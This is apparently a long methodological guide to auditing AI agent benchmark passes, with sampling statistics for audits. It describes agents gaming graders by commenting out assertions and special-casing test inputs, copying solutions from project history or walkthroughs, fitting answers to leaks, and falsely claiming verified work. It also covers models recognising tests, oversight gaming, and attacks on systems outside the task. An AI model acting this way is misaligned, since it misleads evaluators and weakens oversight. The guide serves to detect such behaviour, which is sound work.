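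Few invalid results are this blatant. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) flagged any kernel whose runtime was more than 10% below the physical limit. This check flagged few kernels, because most attempts to game the test weren't fast enough to trigger it. Other checks, including a language model that read the code, removed many more. For one set-up using GPT-5.2, the average speedup fell from 5.34 times to 2.85 times after filtering. The unfiltered figure was physically possible, and an evaluator could easily have believed it.

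### Odd patterns among the passes

An agent that solves hard tasks while failing easy ones may have found the answers to some of the hard ones instead of solving them. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling such cases if the evaluator has independent information about difficulty. Other models' pass rates are a better guide to difficulty than human opinion, since some tasks that people find hard are easy for models.

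Item response theory, a method from educational testing, measures how unusual a pattern of passes and failures is. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a pass is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). If a is 1, a model with an ability of 0 passes a task of difficulty −2 about 88% of the time and a task of difficulty 2 about 12% of the time. It has about a 78% chance of passing the easy task and failing the hard one, and about a 1.4% chance of the reverse. Both patterns score one out of two, so the total score doesn't distinguish them.

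In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a statistic of this kind to detect models that they had told to be extra cautious on parts of a safety test. It caught at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. They did not try it on inflated scores. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) comes closer to that problem. On medical questions, most weak models that correctly answered at least three very hard questions (those that fewer than 20% of models got right) had answer patterns that didn't fit their overall ability. Lucky guesses can also produce such patterns. The method would miss an agent that looks up every answer, because passing easy and hard tasks alike would make it look very able.

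A pass in very few steps suggests that the agent remembered the answer, found it quickly or satisfied a test that checks too little. It may also mean that the task is easy, so the evaluator should compare the run with other passes on the same task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office-style work, describes an audit in which the developers used high reward for little work as one of their signals. The audit confirmed reward hacking in 4 of 4,352 runs, all on the same task, so one bad run is a good reason to check the others on that task.

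Looking up an answer can also take a long time. The agent in Poolside's git-history example printed the later change at its 20th step. In a GPT-5.4 run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent was searching for a published solution at step 137, almost 20 minutes in.

### Passes on tasks that cannot be solved

If an honest agent can't pass a task, a pass shows that something is wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. A "one-off" change alters one expected value, for instance by requiring 3 where the description implies 2. A "conflicting" change keeps the original check and adds another that contradicts it.

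Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For the tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original human fix and on an empty patch, both of which should fail. They threw out the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes where either the fix or the empty patch passed. Under the main instructions, agents had to follow the description, and to stop and report any test that contradicted it, so an agent could pass only by breaking them.

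GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. Agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognised particular test inputs, changed how Python compares values, or counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

These rates don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because the agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions per run. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate almost to zero. Changing the wording of the instructions also had a large effect, lowering GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on one set of tasks. An evaluator who adds a few impossible tasks to a benchmark should therefore give the agent the same instructions, tools and access as on the real tasks.

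Tasks of this design catch agents that exploit the grader, but they miss agents that look up the answer. The original human fix fails the altered tests, so an agent that copied it from the project's history would fail too. Poolside's git-history leak could have gone unnoticed for this reason. Tasks whose tests require a detail that the description never mentions are better for catching looked-up answers. The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved on SWE-bench Verified were of this kind, though OpenAI had not planted them. When an agent passes such a task, the evaluator should first confirm that the task really is impossible.

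### Quick checks before reading

Some explanations are easy to test, starting with a rerun. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can change by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and by more than 5 points between harnesses. If the second score falls back into the predicted range, the first was probably luck or a temporary fault. If the high score repeats, luck is unlikely, but a leak is still possible because any leaked answers would also be available in the second run.

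The evaluator should then compare the configuration with the one the forecast was based on, including the harness, tools, internet access, time limits and number of attempts. A direct test is to run an older model in the new configuration. If its score also rises sharply, the set-up is probably the cause.

The next thing to check is the number of tasks counted, because a score can rise when crashed runs are left out. A model that passes 90 of 200 tasks scores 45%, but if 40 of its failed runs crash and drop out of the total, it scores 90 out of 160, or 56%. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs from their data and checked that every model had the same number of runs on each test.

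The grader's version matters for a similar reason. Poolside's staff repaired some containers and graders that had failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as limits on how often they could contact outside servers. Such repairs can raise a score even if the model hasn't changed.

The last quick check is to list the tasks that changed from fail to pass and those that changed from pass to fail. A net gain of 30 tasks could consist of 50 new passes and 20 new failures. If the runs differed only by luck, the two numbers should be roughly equal. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, divides their difference by the square root of their sum. Here that is 30 / √70, or about 3.6, and luck alone rarely produces a value above 2. If most of the new passes come from one software project, its container may contain leaked answers. If they are spread evenly, a change to the grader or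 a real improvement is more likely.

### Why some auditing must be routine

Comparing a score with a forecast reveals invalid passes only when they push the score outside the forecast range. A score can include invalid passes and still match the forecast exactly, as in the earlier 100-task example.

Pass/fail scores also have no outliers. METR could look for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, but not on HCAST, its set of software tasks, because many HCAST runs are scored pass/fail and no score can exceed 1.

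Even in Poolside's case, surprise led staff to only the first leak. After fixing the git history, they read samples and found the searches on GitHub and the wider web, some of them on other benchmarks. Poolside now argues for reviewing samples continuously, and uses both people and language models to do it.

Other teams audit runs whatever the score. Luo and colleagues sent all 3,810 passing runs in their main analysis to a language-model judge, including those where an earlier automatic scan had found nothing. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models read every run and people checked each reported exploit against the agent's commands, its instructions and the grader. Evaluators who can't audit this many runs can still read a small random sample of passes from every evaluation, including those whose scores matched the forecast.

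## How a run can pass without doing the task

A reviewer reading a passing run can start by working out where the accepted result came from. If the agent didn't get it by doing the task as intended, it usually did one or more of six things: found the solution somewhere, exploited the grader, received the answer from the harness, produced the required effect another way, guessed, or submitted poor work that the grader failed to reject. Safety tests need different questions, because passing one often means that the model did not do something.

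### Finding the solution

Many benchmarks reuse problems that people have already solved, so the agent may be able to find a solution in the project's version history, on the web, or in a file that the test's builders forgot to remove. CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where the agent solves the task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug could read the documentation, but not a fix that hasn't been written yet.

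Cybench takes its hacking challenges from past competitions, and walkthroughs of many are online. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for text in the flag's format, and submitted the match in its next turn. CAISI found three such passes by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. Agents had also found a Cybench solution that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

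There are three typical signs that an agent copied a solution: a command that searches the project's history, the web or unrelated folders; output that contains the solution; and a submission that matches that output. A search alone is weak evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 open later changes to a project, but never the one that fixed the issue it was working on. In two runs, o3 did read newer versions of the code it had to repair, using internet access that CAISI had provided so that agents could install software.

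Searching for one known web address can miss copied solutions, because the same solution often exists in several places. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, the agent must reconstruct the description file of an industrial robot. Luo and colleagues found that three models had each downloaded an existing description from a different repository.

### Exploiting the grader

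An agent can pass without doing the task by writing code that recognises the tests' inputs, removing the failing check, or tampering with the grading program.

In CAISI's example from SWE-bench Verified, an assertion (a line of code that stops a program if a condition is false) was failing because certain keys and values overlapped. The problem report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini instead commented out the assertion, so it no longer ran, and the tests passed. CAISI found that o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by removing checks or by adding code to handle particular test cases. It found no such passes by the other four models it examined on that benchmark, which included GPT-5 and o3.

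In a transcript, this looks like an edit that deletes or weakens a check, or new code containing values that appear in the tests but have no basis in the task. The auditor then has to work out whether the edit affected the grade. CAISI also saw agents rewrite SWE-bench's test files to change the expected results or skip failing tests. Those edits did not affect the grade, because the grading program restores the test files before running them. If an agent tried this and also fixed the bug properly, the fix still earned the pass, but the attempt is worth recording as evidence of how the model behaves.

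### A harness that supplies the answer

The harness supplies the model's instructions and passes it every message, so the model can receive an answer without looking for it. This matters most on leaderboards such as Terminal-Bench's, where entrants can use their own harness. An entrant could raise the score a lot by adding notes on the test's tasks to the instructions, and the model would only be following its instructions.

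Luo and colleagues describe a run on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which a user message leaked the first six characters of the correct answer, a hash (a string that a program computes from some input). After viewing the image it was given to work from, the agent made up a constant and ran it through a chain of hash calculations whose result began with those six characters. Nothing in the task justified the constant, and the researchers concluded that the agent had tuned its output to the leak. If the characters were hexadecimal digits, as they usually are in a hash, an arbitrary constant would match all six about once in 17 million tries, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

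A run can also pass because the harness malfunctions. τ-bench tests customer service agents, with a second language model playing the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried the action out. Some of these runs passed by accident, which can happen when the agent was about to make a wrong change and the early ending leaves the database in the state the grader checks for.

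To find runs that passed because the instructions gave away part of the answer, the auditor compares the instructions in the transcript with the benchmark's official task text and looks for parts of the answer that appear before the agent has done any work. The auditor needs the complete instructions, because a harness can add text that the published transcript omits. If that text contains part of the answer, the run looks like an unusually quick success.

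### Another route to the required effect

Some graders check only for an effect. In CVE-Bench, agents must attack a server through a vulnerability listed in the public CVE catalogue. The grader checks the server for a sign of success, such as a new file or a loss of service.

One task required a specially formed request to send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent so much data that the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a pass. Four other models passed tasks in CAISI's 15-task version of CVE-Bench without using the intended vulnerability, and several of them found the same loopholes in the same tasks. CVE-Bench's developers have since released a version that closes some loopholes of this kind.

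The server goes offline in these transcripts, but no step uses the vulnerability that the task specified. An auditor who doesn't know what the intended attack looks like can easily miss this, because flooding a server is a real attack and the agent visibly works hard at it. The pass would be valid in a test of whether a model can take a server offline by any means, but CVE-Bench measures whether it can exploit a particular flaw. The flooding run is no evidence of that, even if the instructions never ruled out flooding.

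### Guessing

In CAISI's analysis of flag guessing, all 14 models guessed a flag on at least one Cybench task, usually by combining words from the challenge description, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses was right, because flags are too long and arbitrary to guess.

Short answers are much easier to guess than flags. If the answer is one of ten equally likely categories, an agent that makes five different guesses has a 50% chance of passing. In the Cybench runs that Dubois and colleagues used as their example, agents could submit as many answers as they liked. That does little harm when the answer is a flag, but an agent with unlimited submissions would pass every multiple-choice question by trying each option.

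Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked for unsupported answers on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. Their program searches for each value from an accepted answer in the output of commands the agent ran, the files and instructions it read, and the text it typed itself. If a correct value appears only in the text the agent typed, the transcript shows no calculation behind it. All five agent set-ups they tested had passes like this, although the highest rate was ten times the lowest.

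A missing calculation doesn't prove that the agent guessed, since transcripts often lack the model's reasoning, and some tasks allow a direct answer anyway. The program therefore only flags values with no visible calculation for review. It misses made-up values that the agent prints from a script, because these look calculated.

An agent that keeps editing a program until it passes all the visible tests is not guessing in this sense. Programmers work that way too, and the pass is valid if the final program does what the task required.

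### Wrong or incomplete work that the grader accepts

The last explanation is that the agent makes an ordinary mistake or leaves something out rather than taking a shortcut, and the grader doesn't check that part of the work.

Luo and colleagues give two examples. In one, from SWE Atlas TW, the agent had to write seven tests for an existing program. It wrote all seven and they ran successfully, but it put them in a new file when the grading criteria required an existing one. The grader gave full credit anyway. In the other, from the tool-use benchmark MCP Atlas, the agent tried to read an article that listed works of art. The page it fetched contained the introduction but not the list. The agent still stated that the work in question was number 17, that this was explicit in the article, and that it had verified everything. It also added a gallery number that nothing in the retrieved text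 supported.

The researchers classed both passes as unearned, but neither as a violation. Misplacing a file is not an exploit. The agent probably invented the claims about the article, but the transcript doesn't show that it did so to exploit a weakness in the grader, or that the claims caused the pass.

The answer about the artwork is the more serious failure, because nothing supported it. The seven tests worked, and a maintainer could move them to the right file in a minute, so a reasonable auditor might blame an unclear instruction and let the pass stand. To catch cases like these, the auditor looks for the step that met each requirement in the instruction and the step that supports each claim in the agent's final message.

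### Deliberate and accidental passes

Most of these passes can happen without the agent intending to cheat. Intent doesn't affect whether a pass is invalid, but it matters a great deal when the evaluator describes the model's conduct or decides whether to repair the test or retrain the model.

| How the run passed | How it can happen by accident | What a deliberate case looks like |
|---|---|---|
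| Finding the solution | An ordinary search of the code turns up a later fix | The agent asks for the finished file and copies it |
| Exploiting the grader | The agent removes a check that it wrongly thinks is out of date | The agent writes code that recognises the test's inputs |
| Answer from the harness | A message leaks part of the answer | A developer adds answers to the instructions, or the agent fits its output to a leak |
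| Another route | The agent thinks that any method will do | The agent notes which method the task requires and uses another |
| Guessing | A flawed calculation happens to give the right answer | The agent submits possible answers without working on the problem |
| Weak grading | The agent overlooks a requirement | The agent knows that the work is unfinished and reports it as complete |

The agent's own words are often the best evidence. In another SWE Atlas TW run, the agent had to write a test file but fetched the project's own version from a public site. It asked for the source "verbatim", and its submission then had the same test structure and expected values. Luo and colleagues took the word "verbatim" as a sign that the agent meant to copy the file and hadn't just come across it.

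### Clumsy runs that are still valid

A passing run can look bad and still be valid. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured how agents reach correct patches, using 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, which left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 had passed.

Their program labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). The label depends on what has happened so far: reading a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards. For each task, the program then merges several passing runs into a branching map of known ways to solve it, always leaving out the run it is about to score. Each run gets a score out of 100:

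q = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stage completeness + 0.12 × workflow similarity + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

All six terms range from 0 to 100. Coverage is the share of steps on the best-matching known route that also appear in the run. Coherence is high when the agent moves from exploring to editing to checking, and falls when the agent backtracks or blindly retries. Stage completeness is the share of the route's stages that the run matches at least once. Workflow similarity compares the order of the stages. Alignment measures whether the run visits the steps on the map in roughly the right order. The outcome term is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

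A lucky pass is a passing run that scores below 47. The cut-off comes from a pilot study, in which a score of about 47 on a related scale best separated passing runs from failing ones, so a lucky pass is roughly one whose steps look like those of a failing run. Of the 1,136 passes, 122 (10.7%) were lucky, 785 were solid and 229 were ideal. The lucky share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

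The researchers sorted the 122 lucky passes into five types, and most of them would not count as invalid.

| Type of lucky pass | Runs | Is it an invalid pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | No, if the patch does the job |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 | Yes, if the missing part belonged to the task |
| Short run with no checking | 19 | Not for that reason alone |
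| Unusual but valid approach | 15 | No |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 | No |

Only the partial fixes are likely to be invalid, and they make up 3.6% of passing runs. That figure is uncertain because the program assigned the types from signals such as low coverage, without testing whether each patch was incomplete. Quoting 10.7% as the share of invalid passes would wrongly include 15 runs that were unusual only because they took a different, valid approach.

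AgentLens could also miss serious cases, such as an agent copying a fix from the project's history. It builds its maps from passing runs, so if several agents had copied the fix in those runs, the maps would include copying as a known way to solve the task. An agent that read some code, copied the fix and ran the tests might then get a good score.

The measure is still useful for other purposes. Developers often train new models on transcripts of passing runs, and Sahoo and colleagues point out that selecting these by outcome alone treats muddled and direct runs as equally good examples. A company may also care how an agent works if each test is expensive to run or the agent's actions are hard to undo. Each time an agent blindly retried something, it wasted an average of 11.4 steps in lucky passes, compared with 2.7 in ideal runs.

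### Right results reached by breaking rules

In customer service, whether an agent follows the rules can matter as much as the final state of the database. Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if it ends in the correct state but breaks the required procedure. For example, an agent might skip an authorisation step or tell the customer about a policy that doesn't exist.

The researchers tested three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four runs per task. GPT-5 judged each transcript, using the company policy and the expected outcome as references. It checked whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy accurately, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data that matched what it had retrieved. It also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Each check scored 1 or 0, and the researchers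 multiplied the six scores by the original pass or fail, so one violation turned a pass into a failure.

| Model | Retail score, before and after the checks | Airline score, before and after the checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79%, 58% | 60%, 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61%, 27% | 48%, 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68%, 16% | 40%, 9% |

Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of passes had at least one violation. The checks also changed the ranking on the retail tasks, where Mistral scored higher than Kimi before them and much lower afterwards. The researchers read all 131 airline passes that the judge had rejected and agreed with it in about 94% of cases for GPT-5 and Kimi and 95% for Mistral. Some of the judge's errors were over minor differences in wording, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different.

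These figures overstate the share of invalid passes, because the violations vary so much in importance. τ-bench gives the agent the company's policy, so a pass is invalid if the agent took an action the policy forbids. Such actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations on the airline tasks. Another 30% were misstatements of policy, which could seriously mislead a customer but invalidate a pass only if the score is meant to cover what the agent says as well as what it does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally disqualifying, and they suggest weighting violations by risk.

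The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes found a similar pattern with different tasks in a joint exercise. Agents often completed a task but also mishandled data, for instance by reading information they didn't need or sending it to the wrong people (Singapore AISI, 2026). None of the three agents was both fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. The institutes concluded that evaluators should measure capability and data handling separately. Separate scores seem better than a combined one if readers need to know which of the two went wrong.

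### Whether such passes should count

A pass should count if the same behavior would have succeeded in the situation the score is meant to predict. Copying a fix from a project's later history does not meet this standard, because no such fix exists when a bug is new. Reading a library's documentation meets it, as does borrowing ideas from a similar program, which Poolside's agent did on a graphics task. A clumsy run that produces a working patch should also count, because the user gets what they asked for.

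If a run is scored as a pass on "exploits this vulnerability" when it actually flooded the server, readers will draw the wrong conclusion. The shortcut may still be evidence of ability, because finding one can take skill. This matters particularly in tests of hacking, where a talent for finding unguarded routes is part of what governments worry about. An evaluator who throws out the pass can keep that evidence by recording the shortcut as a separate finding.

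A doubtful pass may be unreliable rather than invalid. Sediqin and colleagues trusted a pass only if the benchmark's grader gave the same verdict again, the answer was traceable, the agent had made no serious false claim about its work, and the result held up over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam met all four conditions. If an agent solves a task honestly in only one of five runs, that pass fails the last condition, but it is still valid and should count toward pass@1. The other 65 passes are therefore not all invalid, and the researchers report the results for each condition separately as well as together.

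### Passing a safety test

Many safety tests measure whether a model avoids doing something, such as obeying a harmful request or attacking a system outside its task. A run in which nothing happens therefore passes. The pass is weak evidence of safety unless the model had an opportunity to misbehave, was capable of taking it, and behaved as it would outside a test.

A broken tool can let an agent pass a safety test by removing its chance to fail. *How agents fail* describes a set of tests in which agents could come across traps such as hidden malicious instructions and exposed passwords. In one case, all 16 scenarios passed with no tool calls. The software that confined the agent to its own folder had treated two names for the same location as different places, so the agent couldn't open any files. It took hours to find the fault, which was fixed with one line of code. The scores alone suggested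 perfect safety, but anyone reading the transcripts would have seen at once that the agents had done nothing.

Runs in which the model had no real opportunity to misbehave also weaken results that look statistically strong. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 runs and had a real opportunity in every one, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below 3%. If it had the opportunity in only 20 of them, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%.

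An agent can pass a test of whether it follows improper instructions by never finding them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that accounts for this. The agent has a browsing task but no internet connection, and it can reach a simulated message board where other agents appear to have left improper instructions. In one analysis, OpenAI counted a run as correct only if the model found the board and did not follow the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Both models found the board at least 97.5% of the time, so a lack of opportunity can't explain Astra's result.

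Refusals can also hide behaviour. A model that declines to help with a research project can't sabotage it, so the results of a sabotage test need to include the refusal rate. AISI reported this rate for Astra, and found no sabotage and very few refusals.

A model may also pass because it can't do the forbidden thing. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted a second flag in a nearby system that was outside the task. Reaching that flag was about as hard as solving some of the benchmark's easier problems, so a weak model might have left the system alone because it didn't know how to attack it. Astra never attacked the system, but inability is unlikely to be the reason. OpenAI rates Astra as more capable at hacking than Sol, which mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting.

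The hardest possibility to rule out is that the model recognised the test. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages revealed the full path of the folder where the test was running, and the path included a name such as "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues note that researchers discovered this only later. A model that saw such a message may have refused because it recognised the test. The clue was in a tool's output, so a reader who looks only at the request and the final refusal would miss it.

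Developers call this evaluation awareness, and it has already made some results unusable. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of staged scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail and other crimes. The model had often written that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised the test in runs where it didn't say so. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also found significant awareness in Claude Mythos 5 that the model did not always put into words, so a count of written mentions gives only a minimum.

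OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning by a model about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. OpenAI suggests treating tests with a lot of metagaming much like tests whose answers the model saw in training.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to the test with the planted flag. It reads OpenAI's charts as showing that Astra reasoned about grading in about half of the runs, and showed oversight gaming in 3.4% of the runs that OpenAI counted as correct. The post argues that Astra may also have recognised the test without writing that it had, so its perfect record is weak evidence.

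The first of those figures is less worrying than it sounds, because OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning about grading was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, and a model can suspect that without noticing the trap. The post also gives Sol's rate of falsifying data in a separate test as 0.36% instead of 36%, which makes Astra's improvement look far smaller than it was. But its point about silent awareness is sound, and counting written remarks can't settle whether a model noticed something it didn't write down. Apollo Research, which ran the falsification test, similarly concluded that low rates of misbehaviour like Astra's were not substantial evidence either way. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but it mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

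One partial check is to exclude the runs in which a model says it suspects a test and see whether the result holds. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, and Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, the difference was about 57%. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

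Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked systems outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, some of those failures would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. AISI doesn't yet know whether it did. It notes that in past security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

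## Choosing which passing runs to read, and how many

A benchmark of 500 tasks can produce 300 passes, and an auditor may need an hour to judge each one, so most auditors read a sample. The right sample depends on whether they want to find out if any passes are invalid or estimate how many are.

A team deciding whether to repair a test may need only one confirmed invalid pass, so it can read the most suspicious runs and stop when it finds one. To correct a score, a team needs to know what share of passes are invalid, so it also has to read some that don't look suspicious.

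Estimating how common a problem is usually takes far more reading than finding one example of it. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the example of a cattle population in which about 15% of animals are expected to have antibodies to the disease brucellosis. A vet would have to test 545 animals to be 95% sure of estimating that percentage to within three percentage points, but only 19 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one animal with antibodies.

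The two aims also need different stopping rules. Suppose 5% of passes are invalid, and an auditor reads random passes until finding an invalid one, then estimates the invalid rate as one divided by the number read. Over many audits, this estimate would average about 16%, because finding an invalid pass early produces a very high estimate. An auditor who wants an estimate should fix the sample size in advance and read the whole sample.

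### The chance of finding an invalid pass

Let p be the invalid-pass share and n the number of passes the auditor reads, chosen at random. Each pass has a probability of 1 − p of being valid, so the chance that all n are valid is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one invalid pass is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of passing runs have a given problem, an auditor who reads n passing runs at random has a chance of about (1 − p)^n of missing all of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs that number to be no more than 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. The auditor should therefore read 59 passing runs if p is 5%, and 299 if p is 1%.

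The formula assumes the auditor recognises every invalid pass. If the auditor recognises only a fraction r of them, p × r replaces p. The table shows the effect when r is 80%.

| Share of passes that are invalid | Passes to read if the auditor recognises every invalid one | Passes to read if the auditor recognises 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 18 |
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
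| 1% | 299 | 373 |

CAISI warns that spot-checking may not be enough to catch infrequent behaviour such as cheating. By the formula, an auditor who reads 20 random passes has a 64% chance of finding an invalid one if 5% of passes are invalid, but only an 18% chance if 1% are.

The auditor doesn't know p in advance, so has to decide what share would be worth detecting. Veterinarians call this share the design prevalence. One way to choose it is to ask how many invalid passes would change a decision. Suppose a model scores 64% and its rival 62%. If 3% of the first model's passes are invalid, discounting them would lower its score by 1.9 points and remove nearly all of its lead. The auditor would need to read 99 passes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one invalid pass at that rate.

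### When every pass in the sample is valid

An auditor who finds no invalid passes in a sample can use the same formula to find an upper limit on p. The limit is the value at which such a sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For samples of more than about 30, the solution is very close to 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If all 60 passes in a random sample are valid, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all passes are invalid.

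*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) explained the rule to surgeons, who were publishing series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic blood vessel injuries. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The paper called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation based on one such series. A small sample of passing runs that shows no cheating is equally weak evidence that a benchmark is free of it.

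In their main comparison, Luo and colleagues found no violations on the 96 SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-6 Astra passed, and gave an upper limit of 3.85% for the violation rate. The rule of three gives 3.1%. Their limit is higher mainly because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows 5% at the upper end.

The limit also applies only to what the readers were looking for. On 4 of those 96 tasks, the judges classed Astra's pass as unearned without finding a violation. An auditor who reported "none in 96" without specifying "no violations" would mislead people reading the report.

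A reader who misses some invalid passes has to raise the limit. If the reader recognises a fraction r of them, the limit becomes 3 / (n × r). For example, if a reader who recognises 80% of invalid passes finds none in a sample of 60, the limit is 6.25%.

### When the sample is a large part of the passes

The formulas so far treat the supply of passes as endless. If there are only 100 passes and an auditor reads 60, most of the evidence is already in, and the limit should be lower. For N passes, of which D are invalid, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of the invalid ones is:

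C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

As before, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Inspectors of live animals use the same mathematics. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the example of a consignment of 100 salamanders, 3 of them infected. By this formula, an inspector with a perfect test would have to swab 63 salamanders for a 95% chance of finding at least one infected animal.

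If an auditor reads 60 of 100 passes and finds them all valid, up to 3 of the other 40 could still be invalid. If 4 of the 100 were invalid, the chance of a clean sample of 60 would be only 2.3%. The limit is 3%, compared with 5% from the rule of three. The correction is much smaller when the auditor reads a smaller share of the passes. For a clean sample of 60 from 320 passes, it lowers the limit from 16 invalid passes to 14.

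Targeted reading is the only practical way to find very rare problems, because random sampling requires a lot of reading even with the correction. The Occamy-1.0 audit confirmed reward hacking in 4 of 4,352 runs. Someone choosing runs at random would have needed to read about 2,300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four.

Reading every pass removes sampling uncertainty, but it can't prove that every pass is valid, because an auditor can misjudge a run or miss a shortcut that the transcript didn't record. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* makes a similar point about animal disease, where certainty that none are infected would require a perfect test of every animal.

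### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every pass is equally likely to be selected, so the share of invalid passes in the sample directly estimates the share in the whole set. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the passes into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each result by the size of the group. In a targeted sample, also called a risk-based sample, the auditor concentrates on the passes most likely to be invalid.

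Auditors can find invalid passes with much less reading if they target suspicious groups. If 45% of the passes in a group are invalid, a random sample of 5 from that group will usually include an invalid one. But a sample taken only from that group can't be used to estimate the share of invalid passes in the whole set, because the other passes had no chance of being selected. An auditor can do both by reading heavily from the suspicious group and adding a random sample of the rest.

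Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks once each and passes 320, for a score of 64%. Forty of the passes have a warning sign, such as very few steps or a search of the project's history. The auditors read all 40 and judge 18 invalid. They then read a random sample of 60 from the other 280 and judge 3 invalid.

The 3 invalid passes are 5% of the random sample, which gives an estimate of 14 invalid passes among the 280 it was drawn from. Adding the 18 from the suspicious group brings the estimate to 32, or 10% of the 320 passes. Removing them leaves 288 valid passes and a corrected score of 57.6%. The auditors could get the same answer by giving each pass in the random sample a weight of 280 / 60, or about 4.7, and each suspicious pass a weight of 1.

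Two simpler calculations give the wrong answer:

| Calculation | Estimated invalid passes | Share of passes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight each group by its size | 32 | 10% | 57.6% |
| Pool the 100 passes and apply the result to all 320 | 67 | 21% | 50.6% |
| Remove only the 21 invalid passes found | 21 | 6.6% | 59.8% |

Pooling doubles the estimate because suspicious passes make up 40% of the passes read but only 12.5% of all passes. Removing only the known cases treats all 220 unread passes as valid, although the random sample suggests that about 11 of them are invalid.

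### How uncertain the estimate is

In this example, the auditors read every suspicious pass, so sampling adds uncertainty only to the estimate for the 280 unsuspicious ones. That estimate is based on only three invalid passes, and another random sample of 60 could easily have contained one or six.

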